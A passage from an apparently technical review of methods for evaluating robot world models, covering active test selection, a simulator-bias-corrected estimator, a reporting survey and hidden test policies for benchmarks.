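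$$\frac{\text{expected information gain}}{\lambda\times\text{switching cost}+1}.$$

The expected information gain is high where different versions of the network disagree, and $\lambda$ sets how much the time needed to switch tasks lowers the score. Suppose $\lambda=0.2$ per minute. A run on the current task with a gain of 1.0 scores 1.0. A run with a gain of 2.5 on a task that takes 10 minutes to set up scores 0.83, so the evaluator stays with the current task.

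Anwar and colleagues tested their method for choosing tests by replaying existing results for 4 to 11 policies on 29 to 81 tasks. With the same test budget, it estimated average performance better than random selection did, but it was only slightly better at estimating the full range of outcomes. They also gave the network the best possible description of each policy, fitted to all the results in advance. This worked no better than arbitrary labels, so one policy's results were apparently of little use for predicting another's. The small number of policies may be the reason, but an auditor shouldn't assume that one family of policies can stand in for another.

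Liao and colleagues kept the policy fixed and chose which conditions to test it in. They varied the object's position, the table height and the camera's viewpoint, which gave more than 700 combinations for each of three tasks. After 30 random runs, they used a statistical model to choose the combinations expected to be most informative about the policy's performance in the others. Within a budget of 100 runs, this approach typically needed 20 to 40 fewer runs than random testing to reach the same accuracy. At a minute per run, that saves 20 to 40 minutes per task, which is modest for one policy but adds up over a large set of test policies.

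All of these methods estimate how well policies perform. An auditor of a world model would instead use them to estimate the difference between predicted and real results. They might not save as much testing in that case, because a model's errors may be less regular than a policy's successes.

### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

A world model or simulator can also contribute to the estimate itself. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim. It runs a policy in simulated versions of many scenes and in a few of the real ones. Let $f_i$ be the simulated score in scene $i$ and $Y_i$ the real score. With $N$ simulated scenes, $n$ of which also have a real run, the estimate of real performance is

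$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated scenes. When 60 of those scenes are also run in reality, the policy succeeds in 68% of them in simulation and 55% in reality. The correction is −13 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 57%.

Whether adding simulated runs to real ones improves the estimate depends on how well the simulator predicts individual scenes. Real runs alone give a variance of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$, where $Y$ is the real score on a scene and $n$ is the number of real runs. Adding a very large number of simulated runs changes the variance to $\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)/n$, where $f$ is the simulated score on the same scene. If real and simulated scores have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the new variance is $2(1-\rho)$ times the old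 one, so the simulated runs help only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. This correlation is across scenes for one policy. A world model can have a correlation of 0.99 across policies and still be poor at predicting which scenes a given policy will fail in.

The experiments used a conventional physics simulator, a robot arm and about 120 objects, with 60 paired tests in each comparison.

| Policy | Correlation across scenes | Real runs saved |
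|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows differ only in whether the test included the fourth starting position, which was harder than the others in both reality and simulation. Without it, the simulator was no use for predicting where π0 would fail. Evaluators can't fix this by running more simulations, because the paired runs limit the precision. For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulated scenes narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160, close to the minimum the paired runs allowed.

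To raise the correlation without more real runs, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for the policy in both settings and averaged the simulated result over 20 starting positions within a two-centimetre square. Another paper with the main title *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate but builds its simulated scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from images.

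For an auditor, the correction term is the more important part of the formula because it directly estimates the model's value error for that policy. Its precision depends only on the paired runs. Combining real and simulated runs can therefore reduce the number of real runs needed to evaluate policies with a world model, but not the number needed to audit the model.

### What published studies include

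Yu and colleagues surveyed which tests researchers report, counting a test if the paper gave at least one number for it. The survey covered about forty recent papers that use world models to train or evaluate policies, or to generate plans and training data for them. The two most common tests were open-loop prediction and the final success of a policy, and many papers reported only those two. About a dozen checked whether the model ranked fixed policies correctly, and essentially none reported an exploitability gap.

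The count comes from the survey's own summary tables, not a check of every appendix, so the exact numbers may be off. It also leaves out relevant work, such as Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 scores, which are enough to calculate the gap, and *Dream-MPC*, which compares predicted and actual returns. Even so, the count shows a serious omission in the surveyed papers, because many of them optimise policies inside their models and so already have the policies they would need.

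For real robots, where the full set of tests is often too expensive, Yu and colleagues propose a minimum:

- On a few tabletop tasks, reset the scene to the same state, try different actions and compare the results with the model's predictions.
- Run three to five anchor policies of clearly different strength in closed loop, and report success rates and rankings with confidence intervals.
- Execute the action sequences that an optimiser rates highest in the model, and report whether they really succeed.

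The second part fits the budget because the policies' success rates are so far apart. Three policies with success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 need about 40 runs each, or 120 in total, which takes two to five hours at the speeds given earlier. Five policies have to be closer together, for example at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so they need about 90 runs each, or 450 in total, which takes about 8 to 18 hours. Ranking five policies correctly is much stronger evidence, because a random ranking would be right only one time in 120, compared with one in six for three policies. Even then, the model may misrank the strongest policies, as with policies A to E earlier.

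Yu and colleagues concede that this minimum can't show whether optimising policies in the model leads to large real improvements, or how badly a thorough search could exploit the model. They consider both largely infeasible to test on real hardware. The third test can reveal an exploitable error, but a few successful action sequences don't rule one out.

### Hidden policies

A benchmark with a public, fixed set of test policies becomes less informative as developers use it. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions of a model that are all equally accurate over a wide range of policies. On the few public policies, each version's score differs from its general accuracy by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the developer submits the version with the best score, that score will be about 0.11 higher than the model's general accuracy, on average, even though nobody has tried to cheat.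 Developers can also train on recordings of the public policies, which teach the model the results of the actions those policies usually take but not of other actions.

To reduce overfitting, Yu and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks or objects hidden until the final evaluation and testing on policy families the developers haven't seen. A slightly altered copy of a public policy isn't enough.

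Hidden families are a lot of work for the organisers, who have to train policies with different designs or data from the public ones, then run each of them in the real system. Five policies with 100 runs each add 500 real runs. The organisers also have to run the closed-loop tests on their own computers, because if a developer hosts the model, every test sends the hidden policy's actions to the developer.

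When the test policies are hidden, each published score reveals a little about them, so the organisers have to limit submissions and replace the policies from time to time. Each replacement requires new training and new real runs, whereas the runs for a public set remain usable for years. Outsiders can't check the policies for mistakes while they are hidden, but the organisers can publish each family of policies when they retire it.

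Organisers don't need to hide a policy that is optimised inside the submitted model, because it doesn't exist until the test begins. But if the optimiser and its settings are public, developers can adjust a model until that optimiser no longer finds its errors. The organisers could keep the settings secret or use several optimisers, though using several would require more real runs for every model.
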